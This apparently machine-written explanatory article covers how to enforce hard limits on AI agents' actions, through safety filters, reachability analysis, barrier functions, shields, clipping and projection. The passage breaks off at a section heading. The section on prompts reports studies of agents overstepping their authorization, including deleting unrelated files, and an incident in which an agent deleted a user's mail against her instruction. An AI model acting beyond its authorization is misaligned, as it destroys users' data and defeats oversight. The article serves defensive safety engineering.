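# Hard Limits on the Actions of AI Agents: Clipping, Filtering and Constrained Sampling

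## What it means to guarantee that an agent stays within limits

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions that take effect outside it, such as setting the current in a robot's motors or deleting a file from a disk. Its operators usually want to rule out some actions altogether. For example, a robot arm must not press on a person beyond a certain force, and an assistant with access to a mailbox must not delete mail without the owner's approval. A limit that every executed action must satisfy is called a *hard constraint*. Control engineers have long enforced such limits on machines. Researchers in reinforcement learning (training a program by trial and error, with a numerical reward for good results) adopted many of their methods, and companies that build language models use closely related methods to restrict the text a model can produce.

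A "guarantee" that an agent stays within limits can mean that violations never happen, that they are unlikely, or only that they are few on average. We need a little notation to distinguish these meanings.

### The agent as a policy

An agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to pick actions. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) defines a policy as a map from the current state of the system to a command. In reinforcement learning, the policy usually maps the state to a probability distribution over actions, and the agent draws an action from that distribution. Researchers write $\pi(a \mid s)$ for the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. A policy with no randomness is the special case where one action in each state has probability 1.

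Actions can be continuous or discrete. A drone's controller sets the thrust of each rotor, which is a continuous quantity, so its policy is typically a bell curve around a value that a neural network computes from the drone's position and speed. A car that chooses between keeping its lane, moving left and moving right has three discrete actions, so its policy is three probabilities that add up to one.

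Language-model agents act through *tool calls*, which are pieces of text that another program reads and executes. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) gives the example of a function that looks up a customer's orders. To call it, the model must supply a table name, the columns, the search conditions and the sort order. The model writes the call one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability distribution over its whole vocabulary, draws a token and appends it to the text. A single action therefore takes dozens of draws, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of those draws.

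*The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (Cao, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent in the same terms as a robot. In its model, the agent first samples private reasoning, which changes nothing in the world, and then samples an external action that depends on that reasoning. Hard limits on actions apply only to the second step, so an agent that reasons at length towards a forbidden deletion stays within its limits as long as the deletion never executes.

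A bell curve never reaches zero, and the softmax function, which turns a network's raw scores into probabilities, returns a positive number for every finite score. Without added limits, both kinds of policy therefore give every action some chance, including the forbidden ones.

### Never, rarely, or seldom on average

In *Safe Learning in Robotics*, Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) describe the possible guarantees using a constraint function $c(x_k, u_k, w_k)$, where $x_k$ is the state at step $k$, $u_k$ is the command and $w_k$ is a random disturbance, such as a gust of wind. The system respects the limit when the function's value is zero or less.

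A *hard* guarantee requires

$$c(x_k, u_k, w_k) \le 0 \quad \text{at every step } k.$$

A *probabilistic* guarantee requires

$$\Pr\big(c(x_k, u_k, w_k) \le 0\big) \ge p$$

for some stated $p$ below one. An *average* guarantee bounds only the expected total over a run of $N$ steps:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} c(x_k, u_k, w_k)\Big] \le d.$$

Brunke and colleagues put the average bound at their lowest level of safety, along with a plain penalty for violations. At this level, the designer only encourages safety.

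If a warehouse robot has a speed limit near people, a hard guarantee means that it never exceeds the limit. Under a probabilistic guarantee with $p = 0.999$, the chance that it is speeding at any given moment is at most 0.1%. If $c$ counts the steps above the limit, an average guarantee with $d = 2$ allows the robot to speed for two steps in every run, or for two hundred steps in one run out of a hundred and never in the others. People in the warehouse would not consider these equally safe. Many average guarantees also discount later steps, which weakens them further. With the common discount factor of 0.99 per step, a violation at step 500 counts for less than a hundredth of one at the start.

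A bound on the average can still provide a useful guarantee. If $c$ counts violations and the budget $d$ is less than one, the chance of any violation during the run is at most $d$, so a budget of 0.001 would limit that chance to one in a thousand. Getting a learning algorithm to stay within such a budget is harder. According to *Enforcing Hard Constraints with Soft Barriers* (2022), methods that limit expected cumulative cost often have trouble bounding the probability of ever reaching an unsafe region, because they do so only indirectly.

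*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) reserves hard limits for cases where a single violation is catastrophic, such as a collision or a breach of voltage limits in a power grid. Softer limits suit training in simulation, or violations from which the machine can recover, such as going slightly too fast. Hard limits require accurate models and considerable caution in what the system is allowed to do.

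A hard guarantee also depends on assumptions. The methods in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) require a model of the system that covers all the disturbances and modelling errors relevant to safety. A guarantee that the agent will never leave its limits therefore holds only if the model is right, and the formula does not include the chance that the model is wrong.

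### How small risks add up

The probabilistic guarantee above applies to one step at a time, and this is easy to overlook. Suppose each action carries a chance $\delta$ of violating the limit, independently of the others. All $n$ actions of a run stay within the limit with probability $(1-\delta)^n$, so the chance of at least one violation is

$$1 - (1-\delta)^n.$$

If each action has a 0.1% risk of a violation ($\delta = 0.001$), the probability of at least one violation in $n = 1{,}000$ actions is $1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63$. The probability is just under 10% after 100 actions, and a violation is almost certain after 10,000. A controller that issues fifty commands a second reaches 1,000 in twenty seconds. To keep the overall risk for 1,000 actions to 1%, the designer would need a per-action risk of about one in 100,000.

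Real errors are seldom independent, and the dependence can lower or raise the chance that a run contains a violation. If a single faulty sensor causes all the violations, they are concentrated in a few runs, and the chance that a given run contains any may stay close to 0.1%. If they are spread so evenly that no run contains two, every run contains exactly one, and the chance is 100%. The only upper bound that holds however the errors are related is the sum of the individual risks, which here is $1{,}000 \times 0.001 = 1$ and so rules nothing out. *Safe Active Dynamics Learning and Control* (2020) likewise objects that limits that hold with high probability at each time step do not make the whole operation safe with high probability. A designer who wants that has to bound the risk of the entire run.

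A hard guarantee doesn't have this problem. Zero risk per action is still zero after a million of them.

### Why penalties fall short

Subtracting points whenever a learning agent breaks a limit makes violations less likely but doesn't guarantee that the agent stays within the limit. Training shifts probability away from the forbidden actions, but if the agent samples its actions from a bell curve or a softmax, that probability never reaches zero. As the previous calculation shows, even a small chance of a violation at each step adds up over a long run.

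Even an agent that learns perfectly may rationally break the rule. Suppose it loses 100 points for a violation, and a shortcut gains 2 points but carries a 1% risk of a violation. The expected penalty is 1 point, so the policy with the highest expected reward takes the shortcut every time. A larger penalty reduces the risk the agent will accept, but not to zero.

For convex problems (roughly, those where any local best solution is also the global best), Schoellig and colleagues note that a sufficiently large linear penalty is *exact*, meaning that it gives the same solution as hard constraints would whenever the constraints can be met. But this theorem concerns the true optimum of a fully specified problem, whereas a trained neural network is an approximate solution to a nonconvex one and covers only the situations that came up in training. In their overview of methods, Schoellig and colleagues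 list the built-in guarantees of model-free reinforcement learning, which learns without a model of the system, as "none intrinsic".

Krasowski and colleagues describe further practical failures. If the reward leaves out a detail, the agent may learn unsafe behaviour that scores well. Human feedback conveys safety rules poorly when they are conditional or rarely apply. Even with a flawless reward, a policy can fail in states unlike those it was trained on. An agent that learns from penalties also has to commit some violations as it learns, which is more tolerable in a simulator than near a person.

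### Why written instructions fall short

An instruction to a language model, such as "do not delete anything without asking", is part of the input $s$ in $\pi(a \mid s)$. It changes the probabilities of actions, often dramatically, but does not make any action impossible.

Telling an agent its limits in the prompt can greatly reduce how often it exceeds them. Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave coding agents harmless requests and counted how often they did more than the user had asked, such as deleting unrelated files. The coding agent Claude Code overstepped in 17.1% of the paired scenarios when the prompt didn't state the authorized scope, and in 0.0% when it did. But a test result of zero doesn't guarantee that the agent will never overstep. Even a hundred runs without a violation are statistically compatible with a true violation rate of almost 3%.

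Users often state their limits incompletely, and agents then exceed them more often. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. They deliberately left the unauthorized action technically possible, so only the agent's own behaviour could prevent it. Across 6,864 runs with four models, agents went beyond their authorization in 19.2%. The best combination of model and surrounding software did so in 10.5% of runs, the worst in 26.6%. They designed the tasks to tempt agents, so these are not rates for everyday use. Extra reasoning made little difference, with an overall rate of 19.3% at low reasoning effort and 19.1% at high. On matched tasks, agents exceeded their authorization more often under ordinary pressures than when they encountered planted malicious text (23.5%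 against 17.6%), so defences against attackers would not solve the problem.

An agent can also lose an instruction. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, let the open-source agent OpenClaw look through her inbox and told it "don't action until I tell you to". It started deleting mail, and she could not stop it from her phone. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), the rule had apparently dropped out while the software was compressing a very large mailbox to fit the model's working memory. This is one secondhand anecdote, but Anthropic also warns in the guide to its product Claude Code that such compression can lose important details, and describes a way to restore critical instructions afterwards.

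### Where a limit can act

Training shapes what the agent tends to do, but for the reasons above it cannot provide a hard guarantee by itself. It is still useful because it can make attempts at forbidden actions rare, so the agent needs less correction. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* therefore recommends combining soft penalties in training with hard filters at execution.

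The next opportunity to enforce a limit is during generation, while the agent is choosing what to do. OpenAI's work on tool calls shows how this differs from training. In 2024 the company wanted its models to produce calls that fit a developer's template exactly. Training brought one model to 93% on OpenAI's own benchmark. The company then added a mechanism that works out, after every token, which tokens could validly come next and gives all the others zero probability, and the score rose to 100%. The mechanism guarantees only the form of the call. A well-formed query can still retrieve the wrong customer's orders, and OpenAI warns that the values inside a call may be mistaken.

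An agent's action can be checked after the model generates it and before it is executed, while it is still only a number or a string. Checks that run after execution are too late to undo anything. Claude Code checks actions before execution. Its permission rules, in Anthropic's words, "are enforced by Claude Code, not by the model", and prompts affect only what the model tries to do. A rule against certain commands blocks a matching call when the model attempts it, while a rule against an entire tool takes effect earlier, by removing the tool from the model's view. Users can also add their own checking script, which blocks the call if it exits with one particular error code. Anthropic's guide specifies that the action goes ahead with any other error code, so a script that crashes may not block anything.

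Post-hoc filtering lets the agent produce any action, checks it before it takes effect, and alters, blocks or replaces it if it fails the check. Generation-time restriction changes the distribution from which the agent samples its actions, so that it never produces a forbidden one.

Cao and colleagues favour restricting generation over filtering, which they call inherently fragile because whoever writes the check must anticipate every possible violation. This is a fair criticism of keyword blocklists, but it also applies to their own method, which defines the permitted actions through yes-or-no tests that somebody has to write just as completely. A filter that applied the same tests and blocked every action that failed would let through nothing that their method excludes.

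Methods can be compared on validity, meaning whether every executed action lies in the permitted set, but also on how close those actions stay to what the agent would have done anyway. A robot that brakes at every doubtful command is safe but of little use. Methods also differ in computation time, since some checks take microseconds while others require solving an optimisation problem before each action. A further question is what happens when no action is permitted. A car already sliding towards a wall may have no acceptable command left, which leaves nothing for a restricted distribution to draw from or for a filter to substitute.

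## Which actions are permitted: keeping a safe next step available

A series of commands can leave a car sliding towards a wall with no acceptable command left, even if none of them caused a collision when it was given. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) calls this the fundamental problem of safety-critical control: an action that seems to violate nothing now can make failure unavoidable later. Whether an action is permitted must therefore depend on what the agent can still do afterwards.

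### A car, a wall and half a second

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s towards a wall 12 m away. It can brake at up to 5 m/s² and accelerate at up to 3 m/s². Its computer issues a new acceleration command $a$ (negative for braking) every 0.5 s, and each command stays in force until the next.

A simple test is whether the car hits the wall during the step. The car travels $10 \times 0.5 + \tfrac{1}{2}a \times 0.5^2 = 5 + 0.125a$ metres, which is 5.375 m even at full throttle. The wall is 12 m away, so every command passes.

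After the step, the car has $7 - 0.125a$ metres left and a speed of $10 + 0.5a$. From speed $v$, full braking stops it in $v^2/(2 \times 5) = v^2/10$ metres. It can still stop only if

$$\frac{(10 + 0.5a)^2}{10} \le 7 - 0.125a.$$

Multiplying by 40 and collecting terms gives $a^2 + 45a + 120 \le 0$, which holds for $a$ between about −42.15 and −2.85. The brakes can't go below −5, so the permitted commands run from −5 to about −2.85.

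| Command (m/s²) | Distance left (m) | Speed (m/s) | Distance needed to stop (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | 6.63 | 11.5 | 13.23 |
| 0 | 7.00 | 10.0 | 10.00 |
| −2 | 7.25 | 9.0 | 8.10 |
| −3 | 7.38 | 8.5 | 7.23 |
| −5 | 7.63 | 7.5 | 5.63 |

If the car coasts for this half second, it hits the wall at about 5.5 m/s even if it then brakes as hard as it can. If it brakes at exactly 2.85 m/s² instead, it can stop in time, but only by braking fully from the next step on.

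### The check and the actions it can verify

Krasowski and colleagues define a *safe state* as one that currently satisfies all the safety rules, and write $\mathbb{S}_s$ for the set of such states. In the example, these are all the states in which the car hasn't hit the wall. They call an action *truly safe* if the system can stay within $\mathbb{S}_s$ for the rest of the run after taking it, provided that later actions are well chosen. The set of truly safe actions in state $s$ is $\mathbb{A}_s(s)$, which for the car is the range from −5 to −2.85.

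For most real systems, nobody can compute $\mathbb{A}_s(s)$ exactly. Designers use a *check* instead, a function $\varphi(s,a)$ that returns 1 if it can verify that action $a$ is safe in state $s$, and 0 otherwise. A result of 0 means only that the check found no proof of safety. The verified actions form the set

$$\mathbb{A}_\varphi(s) = \{a : \varphi(s,a) = 1\},$$

and the check is *sound* if $\mathbb{A}_\varphi(s) \subseteq \mathbb{A}_s(s)$ in every state. A sound check may reject safe actions but never passes an unsafe one. In practice, $\mathbb{A}_\varphi(s)$ is the permitted set.

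Sound checks reject some safe actions because they overestimate the set of states that could follow. A typical check computes all the states an action could lead to, then enlarges that set to cover wind, measurement error and simplifications in the model. If the enlarged set contains no bad state, neither does the real one. If it does contain one, the check has to reject the action, even though the bad state may be there only because of the enlargement. Suppose the car's engineer allows for a wet road by assuming that the brakes deliver only 4 m/s² after the current step. The same calculation then permits only commands of about −4.45 or lower. On a dry road, the check therefore rejects commands between −4.45 and −2.85 even though they are safe.

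A wrongly rejected command makes the car brake earlier than it had to. A wrongly accepted one can put it in a state with no way out, and then the argument for its safety collapses. That argument is an induction. Call a state *verified* if it has at least one verified action, and require the check to return 1 only when every state that could follow is both safe and verified. If the system starts in a verified state, it has a verified action to take. Whatever disturbance then occurs, it arrives in another safe and verified state, where the same reasoning applies. It therefore remains safe until the end of the run. (The final state only has to be safe, since nothing follows it.)

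The induction does not depend on how the agent chooses among verified actions, so the guarantee holds even if the agent is badly trained or chooses at random. It does require that the model cover what really happens and that every action pass the check before it executes. The half-second collision test fails because it establishes that the next state is safe, but not that it is verified.

### Invariant sets

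The definition of the check is circular, since an action is acceptable if the next state has an acceptable action. Designers avoid this by finding an *invariant set* of states, which control engineers call "controlled invariant". From every state in the set, at least one action keeps the system in the set under every disturbance the model allows. If every state in the set is safe, it is enough to check that an action keeps the system in the set. For the car, one such set contains every state in which the distance $d$ to the wall is at least $v^2/10$.

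*SafeSpace* (2026) points out that the safety rules themselves rarely define an invariant set. In *The Safety Filter*, Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) give the example of a drone that hasn't collided with anything but is flying at an obstacle too fast to avoid it. They reserve the term "safe set" for an invariant set that contains no failures, so under their definition the drone is already unsafe, although its state is still safe by the definitions above.

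Finding some invariant set is usually easy. A robot standing still in a static room can stay there forever without a collision, but it does no useful work. Hsu and colleagues recall prototype self-driving cars that took the off-ramp because they could not establish that merging onto a moderately busy highway was safe. Ideally, the designer would find the *maximal* safe set, which contains every state from which safety can be maintained. Blocking only the actions that leave this set still lets the agent achieve everything it could achieve safely. For most robots of practical interest, however, computing the maximal set is intractable, so designers have to balance the size of the safe set they use against the effort of finding it.

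### Reachability analysis

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes the maximal set directly. It treats control as a game in which the controller tries to avoid failure while an adversary picks the worst possible disturbances. The designer supplies a margin $g(s)$, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, which is negative in failed states. Let $F(s,a,w)$ be the state that follows when the agent takes action $a$ and disturbance $w$ occurs. As Hsu and colleagues set out, the computation starts with $V_H(s) = g(s)$ at the end of a horizon and works backwards:

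$$V_k(s) = \min\Big\{ g(s),\ \max_{a}\min_{w} V_{k+1}\big(F(s,a,w)\big)\Big\}.$$

The result, $V(s)$, is the smallest margin the system will have from state $s$ onwards under the best control and the worst disturbances. Once further steps back in time no longer change $V$, the states with $V(s) \ge 0$ form the maximal safe set, and an action is permitted if $V$ stays nonnegative after it under every disturbance. For the car, $V = d - v^2/10$, the gap that remains after the shortest possible stop. This gap starts at 2 m, and braking at 2 m/s² for one step would lower it to −0.85 m.

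The method requires a model of the dynamics and bounds on the controls and disturbances, but it works for nonlinear systems. The standard computation stores $V$ on a grid over all the state variables, and this grid grows quickly as variables are added. With 100 points per variable, the car's two variables need 10,000 grid points, and six variables would need a trillion. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at six continuous variables, while Knoedler, So and colleagues (2025), in *Safety on the Fly*, say fewer than five.

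Neural networks can approximate $V$ for larger systems, but the guarantee is weaker. In *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) trained one for a simulated rocket with six state variables in about two hours on a single graphics card, then used sampling to bound its error with high confidence. In *Reachability Barrier Networks*, Kim, Sharpless and colleagues (2025) trained one for a nine-variable system of three vehicles avoiding one another. At its most cautious setting, their network wrongly classed 0.8% of simulated runs as safe, compared with 28.4% for a popular alternative that learns a safety function without solving the reachability equation. They then used three million simulated runs to estimate the network's errors and shrank the safe set accordingly. After this correction, no runs in their test were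 wrongly classed as safe, but the share wrongly classed as unsafe rose from zero to 6.8%. The corrected network is still safe only with a stated probability, so it doesn't meet the definition of a sound check.

### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* describes an invariant set by a single formula, without a grid. It is a smooth function $h(s)$ that is positive inside the set and zero on its boundary. If the state changes at the rate $\dot{s} = f(s,a)$, then in every state of the set some available action must satisfy

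$$\nabla h(s) \cdot f(s,a) \ \ge\ -\alpha\big(h(s)\big).$$

The left side is the rate at which $h$ changes. On the right, $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$, often $\alpha(h) = \gamma h$ for a positive constant $\gamma$. An action is permitted if it satisfies the inequality, which allows $h$ to fall quickly while the system is far from the boundary, more slowly as it gets closer, and not at all on the boundary.

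For the car, take $h = d - v^2/10$. Distance shrinks at rate $v$ and speed changes at rate $a$, so $h$ changes at the rate $-v - va/5$, and the condition becomes

$$a \le -5 + \frac{5\gamma h}{v}.$$

At the start, $h = 2$ and $v = 10$, so the limit is $-5 + \gamma$. With $\gamma = 1$, the car must brake at 4 m/s² or harder, although 2.85 would have been enough. At 10 m/s, the condition also begins to limit the throttle 26 m from the wall, whereas the exact half-second calculation would allow full throttle until 18.6 m. A larger $\gamma$ makes the condition less restrictive, but Hsu and colleagues show that $\gamma$ must stay below one over the update interval, which is 2 here because the computer updates its command twice a second. Their calculation ignores the small error from treating the rate as constant between updates, so engineers usually add a margin.

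When the action enters the dynamics linearly, as it does for many vehicles and robots, the condition is a linear inequality in the action. A computer can then find the nearest permitted action quickly, even if the system has many state variables. Finding $h$ is the hard part. *Generalizations of Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) calls it notoriously challenging to verify that a proposed function satisfies the definition, particularly for nonlinear systems with tight limits on their inputs.

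Knoedler and colleagues avoid this problem by simulating what a chosen policy would do from a given state and recording the smallest margin along the way. Over an unlimited horizon, this margin is a valid barrier function for any policy, because the best policy would keep a margin at least as large. Full braking gives $d - v^2/10$. Braking at 4 m/s² gives $d - v^2/8$, which is also valid but covers fewer states. In practice the simulation must be finite, and the guarantee holds if the simulation runs past the point where the margin is smallest. The method needs no training, so the function can be recomputed during operation when the model changes.

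A barrier function $h$ protects only the quantity it describes. Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025) show in *When are safety filters safe?* that a filter can keep $h$ positive forever while causing other state variables to grow without limit. They recommend checking that those variables remain bounded before relying on the filter.

### Looking ahead to a safe stop

A designer can also check one plan at a time instead of describing the whole invariant set. This requires a *fallback*, such as braking to a stop, and a small *terminal set* of states in which the fallback can keep the system indefinitely. For the car, these could be the states in which it is at rest short of the wall. Before each action, the computer simulates the action followed by the fallback. It permits the action if the simulated system violates no constraints and ends in the terminal set. The −2.85 calculation was a check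 of this kind. After the agent takes a permitted action, the rest of the simulated plan is still available at the next step, so the induction holds.

Hsu and colleagues apply this to a robot exploring a building without a map. The robot rejects any action that would leave it unable to stop within the space it already knows is free. As long as the building doesn't change, exploring can only add to that space, so a stopping path that lies within it now will remain within it.

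Each check requires only a simulation, so look-ahead works for systems far too complex for a grid. If the model includes disturbances, the check has to follow the set of all possible trajectories, which makes it slower and more cautious. Moving obstacles complicate the choice of terminal set, since a car at rest in a motorway lane isn't safe. Krasowski and colleagues know of no straightforward way to keep the full guarantee with a terminal set that changes over time.

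The choice of fallback and the time of switching to it strongly affect how many safe actions the check can verify. In *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot with a top speed of 1.5 m/s in a narrow hallway. An obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly came through at 3 m/s, and the robot's only refuge was a pocket in the side wall. One method, model predictive shielding, let the robot continue towards its goal only if it could retreat safely after one more control step. The robot kept returning to the pocket and never reached the goal. Another method, gatekeeper, also accepted plans that waited up to ten seconds before switching to the fallback. The robot hid from the first obstacle, then left the pocket and reached the goal. With the same fallback and model, gatekeeper left the original controller in charge for 87.5% of the steps, compared with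 55.3% for model predictive shielding. Checking the possible switching times in parallel took an average of 1.3 milliseconds.

### Shields computed as games

If a system has finitely many states, or a finite model can represent it, a computer can work out all the permitted actions in advance. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) treats the problem as a game on such a model. The environment chooses what happens next, the agent chooses an action, and the agent loses if the game ever reaches an unsafe state. The *winning region* is the set of states from which the agent can always avoid losing, so it is an invariant set. To find it, the computer starts with all the safe states, deletes every state from which the environment can force the game out of the set, and repeats this until there are no more states to delete. The resulting *shield* permits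 exactly the actions that are certain to keep the game in the winning region.

Alshiekh and colleagues' example is a 100-litre hot-water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, and users draw 0 to 1. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. In the worst case, nobody draws water and the tank gains 2 litres a second. A level of 98 litres is therefore a losing state if the valve must stay open for one more second, as is 96 with two seconds left and 94 with three. The shield therefore prohibits opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. The whole game has 602 states.

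This shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model, the action could lead to a violation that no later actions could rule out. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) calls such a shield the *most permissive* one. However, it is the most permissive only relative to the model, and a coarse model makes it more restrictive than the real system requires.

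The computation takes time proportional to the number of game states, according to *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023). But each variable multiplies the number of states, so ten variables with ten values each give ten billion. Krasowski and colleagues consider the method usable only for small discrete state spaces. It does suit rules that involve timing, like the one about the valve, because the model's state can include a counter.

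Newer tools automate most of the work. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software that generates the model from a grid-world simulation and computes the risk of every action in every state. The designer then sets a threshold, the highest acceptable risk. With thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, agents crossing slippery ground near lava still committed a few violations during training. A threshold of zero corresponds to the hard guarantee when the risk is computed against a worst-case opponent.

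### When the actuators are too weak

A safety condition can require an action the machine cannot perform. Braking changes the car's speed directly but its distance from the wall only indirectly, and Choi and colleagues use a form of barrier function designed for such cases. If $h$ is the distance $d$ and both of the method's rate constants are 1, the condition for the car is $a \le d - 2v$. When the car is 12 m from the wall and moving at 10 m/s, the condition requires braking at 8 m/s² or more, but the brakes can provide only 5 m/s².

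This version of the definition assumes unlimited actuators, so it can also be wrong about which states are safe. It classifies a car at 11.5 m/s and 12 m from the wall as safe because unlimited brakes could stop the car almost at once, but the car needs 13.2 m to stop. Knoedler and colleagues note that when inputs are unlimited, the states that have already failed may be the same as those that are doomed to fail. Actuator limits make the two differ, as with this car, which has not hit the wall but can no longer stop in time.

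One remedy is to build the limits into the invariant set from the start, so that some permitted action always exists inside it. The expression $d - v^2/10$ does this with the car's maximum braking. *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (2025) describes *backup* barrier functions, which construct such a set during operation from a fallback that respects the limits.

If no command satisfies both the actuators' limits and the safety condition, one of them has to be relaxed. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) relaxes the safety condition and enforces the limits on range and rate exactly. The method can always produce a command the motors can execute, but it only approximately guarantees that the drone will avoid obstacles. An engineer who clips a computed command of −8 to −5 also puts the actuator limit ahead of the safety condition, perhaps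 without realizing it.

### When no action is permitted

By induction, a system that starts in a verified state always has a verified action. If the permitted set is empty, then the system started in an unverified state, the model was wrong, or the check failed to find an action that exists.

The last case, in which an optimiser runs out of time or fails to find a solution, is the easiest to handle because the plan it verified at the previous step is still good. Krasowski and colleagues describe controllers that continue with that plan until the optimiser succeeds again or the system reaches its terminal set. If the car's computer verified "brake at 3, then brake fully" and finds no new plan at the next step, the car should brake fully. *Physical AI* (2026) lists a fallback for failed optimisation among the requirements for a safety filter, along with sufficiently recent estimates of the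 state. A fallback verified for 10 m/s may not work if the car is doing 12.

A wrong model is a more serious problem. If ice reduces the car's braking to 3 m/s², the car needs 16.7 m to stop but has only 12 m. No command is safe, and the best the car can do is brake as hard as possible and hit the wall at about 5.3 m/s instead of 10 m/s. The designer has to program this last resort separately because the guarantee doesn't cover it.

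In Alshiekh and colleagues' method, a wrong model can instead make the shield permit every action. Their game counts any observation that contradicts the model as a win for the agent, because the shield only has to work in environments that fit the model. After such an observation, every action leads to a "winning" state, so the shield blocks none of them. A system that uses such a shield therefore needs a separate alarm for observations that contradict the model.

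## Clipping and projection: moving an action to the nearest permitted one

Suppose the agent in the car proposes to coast towards the wall, and the check rejects the command. The computer still has to send a command to the brakes, and an obvious choice is the permitted one closest to the proposal, about −2.85 m/s².

If each component of an action has its own range, the computer can find the closest permitted action with two comparisons per component. Fujita and Maeda (2018), in *Clipped Action Policy Gradient*, define clipping to a lower limit $l$ and an upper limit $u$ as

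$$\text{clip}(a, l, u) = \max(\min(a, u),\, l).$$

The limits can be constants, such as a motor's greatest torque, or they can depend on the state, as they do for the car.

Clipping isn't enough when one limit covers several components together. Say a robot has two motors that can each draw between 0 and 2 kW, but its battery supplies at most 1.5 kW. The proposal (1.2, 0.9) respects both motors' ranges and still needs 2.1 kW. *Projection* searches the whole permitted set for the nearest action:

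$$\Phi(s,a) = \arg\min_{a' \in \mathbb{A}_\varphi(s)} \|a' - a\|^2.$$

In this case it takes 0.3 kW from each motor and returns (0.9, 0.6). Clipping is projection onto a box.

The projection has to apply all the limits together. If the robot's software projects the proposal (2, 0) using only the battery limit, it gets (1.75, −0.25). If it then clips the negative value to zero, the result is (1.75, 0), which exceeds the battery limit again. Projecting with both kinds of limit gives (1.5, 0).

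The nearest permitted action also depends on how the designer measures distance. If a change to the first motor counts four times as much as one to the second, the nearest permitted action to (1.2, 0.9) is (1.08, 0.42). The designer has to choose some weighting like this when one component is a speed and another is an angle.

Projection makes the smallest change to the current action, which may not be the smallest change overall. If the car brakes at 2.85 m/s² now, it must brake fully afterwards to stop before the wall. Steady braking at about 4.2 m/s² would also have stopped it in time, and more comfortably.

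### The quadratic program for a barrier function

With a control barrier function $h$, projection becomes a *quadratic program*, an optimisation problem with a squared distance to minimise and linear constraints. Suppose the action enters the dynamics linearly, so that $\dot{s} = f_0(s) + B(s)a$. The filter solves

$$\min_{a'} \tfrac{1}{2}\|a' - a\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h(s) \cdot \big(f_0(s) + B(s)a'\big) \ge -\alpha\big(h(s)\big).$$

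For a single constraint, there is an explicit solution. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, give it for any weighting of the distance. With equal weights, let

$$\eta = \nabla h(s) \cdot \big(f_0(s) + B(s)a\big) + \alpha\big(h(s)\big), \qquad b = B(s)^\top \nabla h(s).$$

The number $\eta$ is the amount by which the proposal satisfies the constraint, or violates it if negative. The vector $b$ is the direction in which changing the action raises $h$ fastest. The executed action is

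$$a^* = a + \frac{\max(0, -\eta)}{\|b\|^2}\, b.$$

A proposal that satisfies the constraint goes through unchanged. Otherwise the filter moves it along $b$ just far enough to satisfy the constraint exactly.

For the car, $h = d - v^2/10$ and $\alpha(h) = h$. At the start $h = 2$ and $v = 10$, so $b = -v/5 = -2$. If the agent proposes to coast, $\eta = -10 + 2 = -8$, and the filter returns $0 + (8/4)(-2) = -4$, which matches the limit of 4 m/s² found earlier.

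The formula needs no solver, so it runs easily on a small onboard computer. It fails when $b$ is zero, because then no action affects how fast $h$ changes at that moment. *Safety of Dynamical Systems with Multiple Non-Convex Unsafe Sets* (2021) points out that some action always satisfies the constraint if $b$ is nonzero. That action may still be beyond what the motors can do, so actuator limits must be added to the program as further constraints. The program then generally needs a numerical solver.

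### What clipping does to a random policy

Suppose an agent draws its action from a normal distribution with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.5, and the permitted range is −1 to 1. The upper limit is 0.4 standard deviations above the mean, so about 34.5% of draws exceed it. Clipping changes all of these to 1. About 0.016% of draws fall below −1, and clipping changes these to −1. The distribution inside the range stays the same.

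The clipped distribution is therefore part curve and part spikes. If $p$ is the original density and $P$ its cumulative distribution, then

$$\Pr(a^* = -1) = P(-1), \qquad \Pr(a^* = 1) = 1 - P(1),$$

and between the limits the density is still $p(a)$. *Marginal Policy Gradients* (2018) gives the same description. The mean falls from 0.8 to about 0.68, because clipping shortens the excess draws by an average of 0.115 over all actions. (Conditioning, which a later section covers, would spread the 34.5% over the permitted range instead.)

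Clipping can make a single-peaked policy execute its most extreme permitted action a third of the time. If the check is sound, that action is still safe, but its only safety margin is whatever the designer built into the check.

The action at the limit may also be a poor one. *Symmetric Behavior Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) gives a small example in which actions range from −1 to 1 and the best is close to −0.96. A normal distribution fitted by one common method had 18.8% of its probability outside the range and earned an average reward of 0.383. Another method produced a narrower distribution, with 3.3% outside the range, and earned 0.703. Under the example's reward formula, an action clipped to −1 earns about 0.28, whereas −0.96 earns about 1. Clipping explains only part of the gap between the two methods, since the wider distribution also produced more poor actions inside the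 range.

### When the nearest action is a poor substitute

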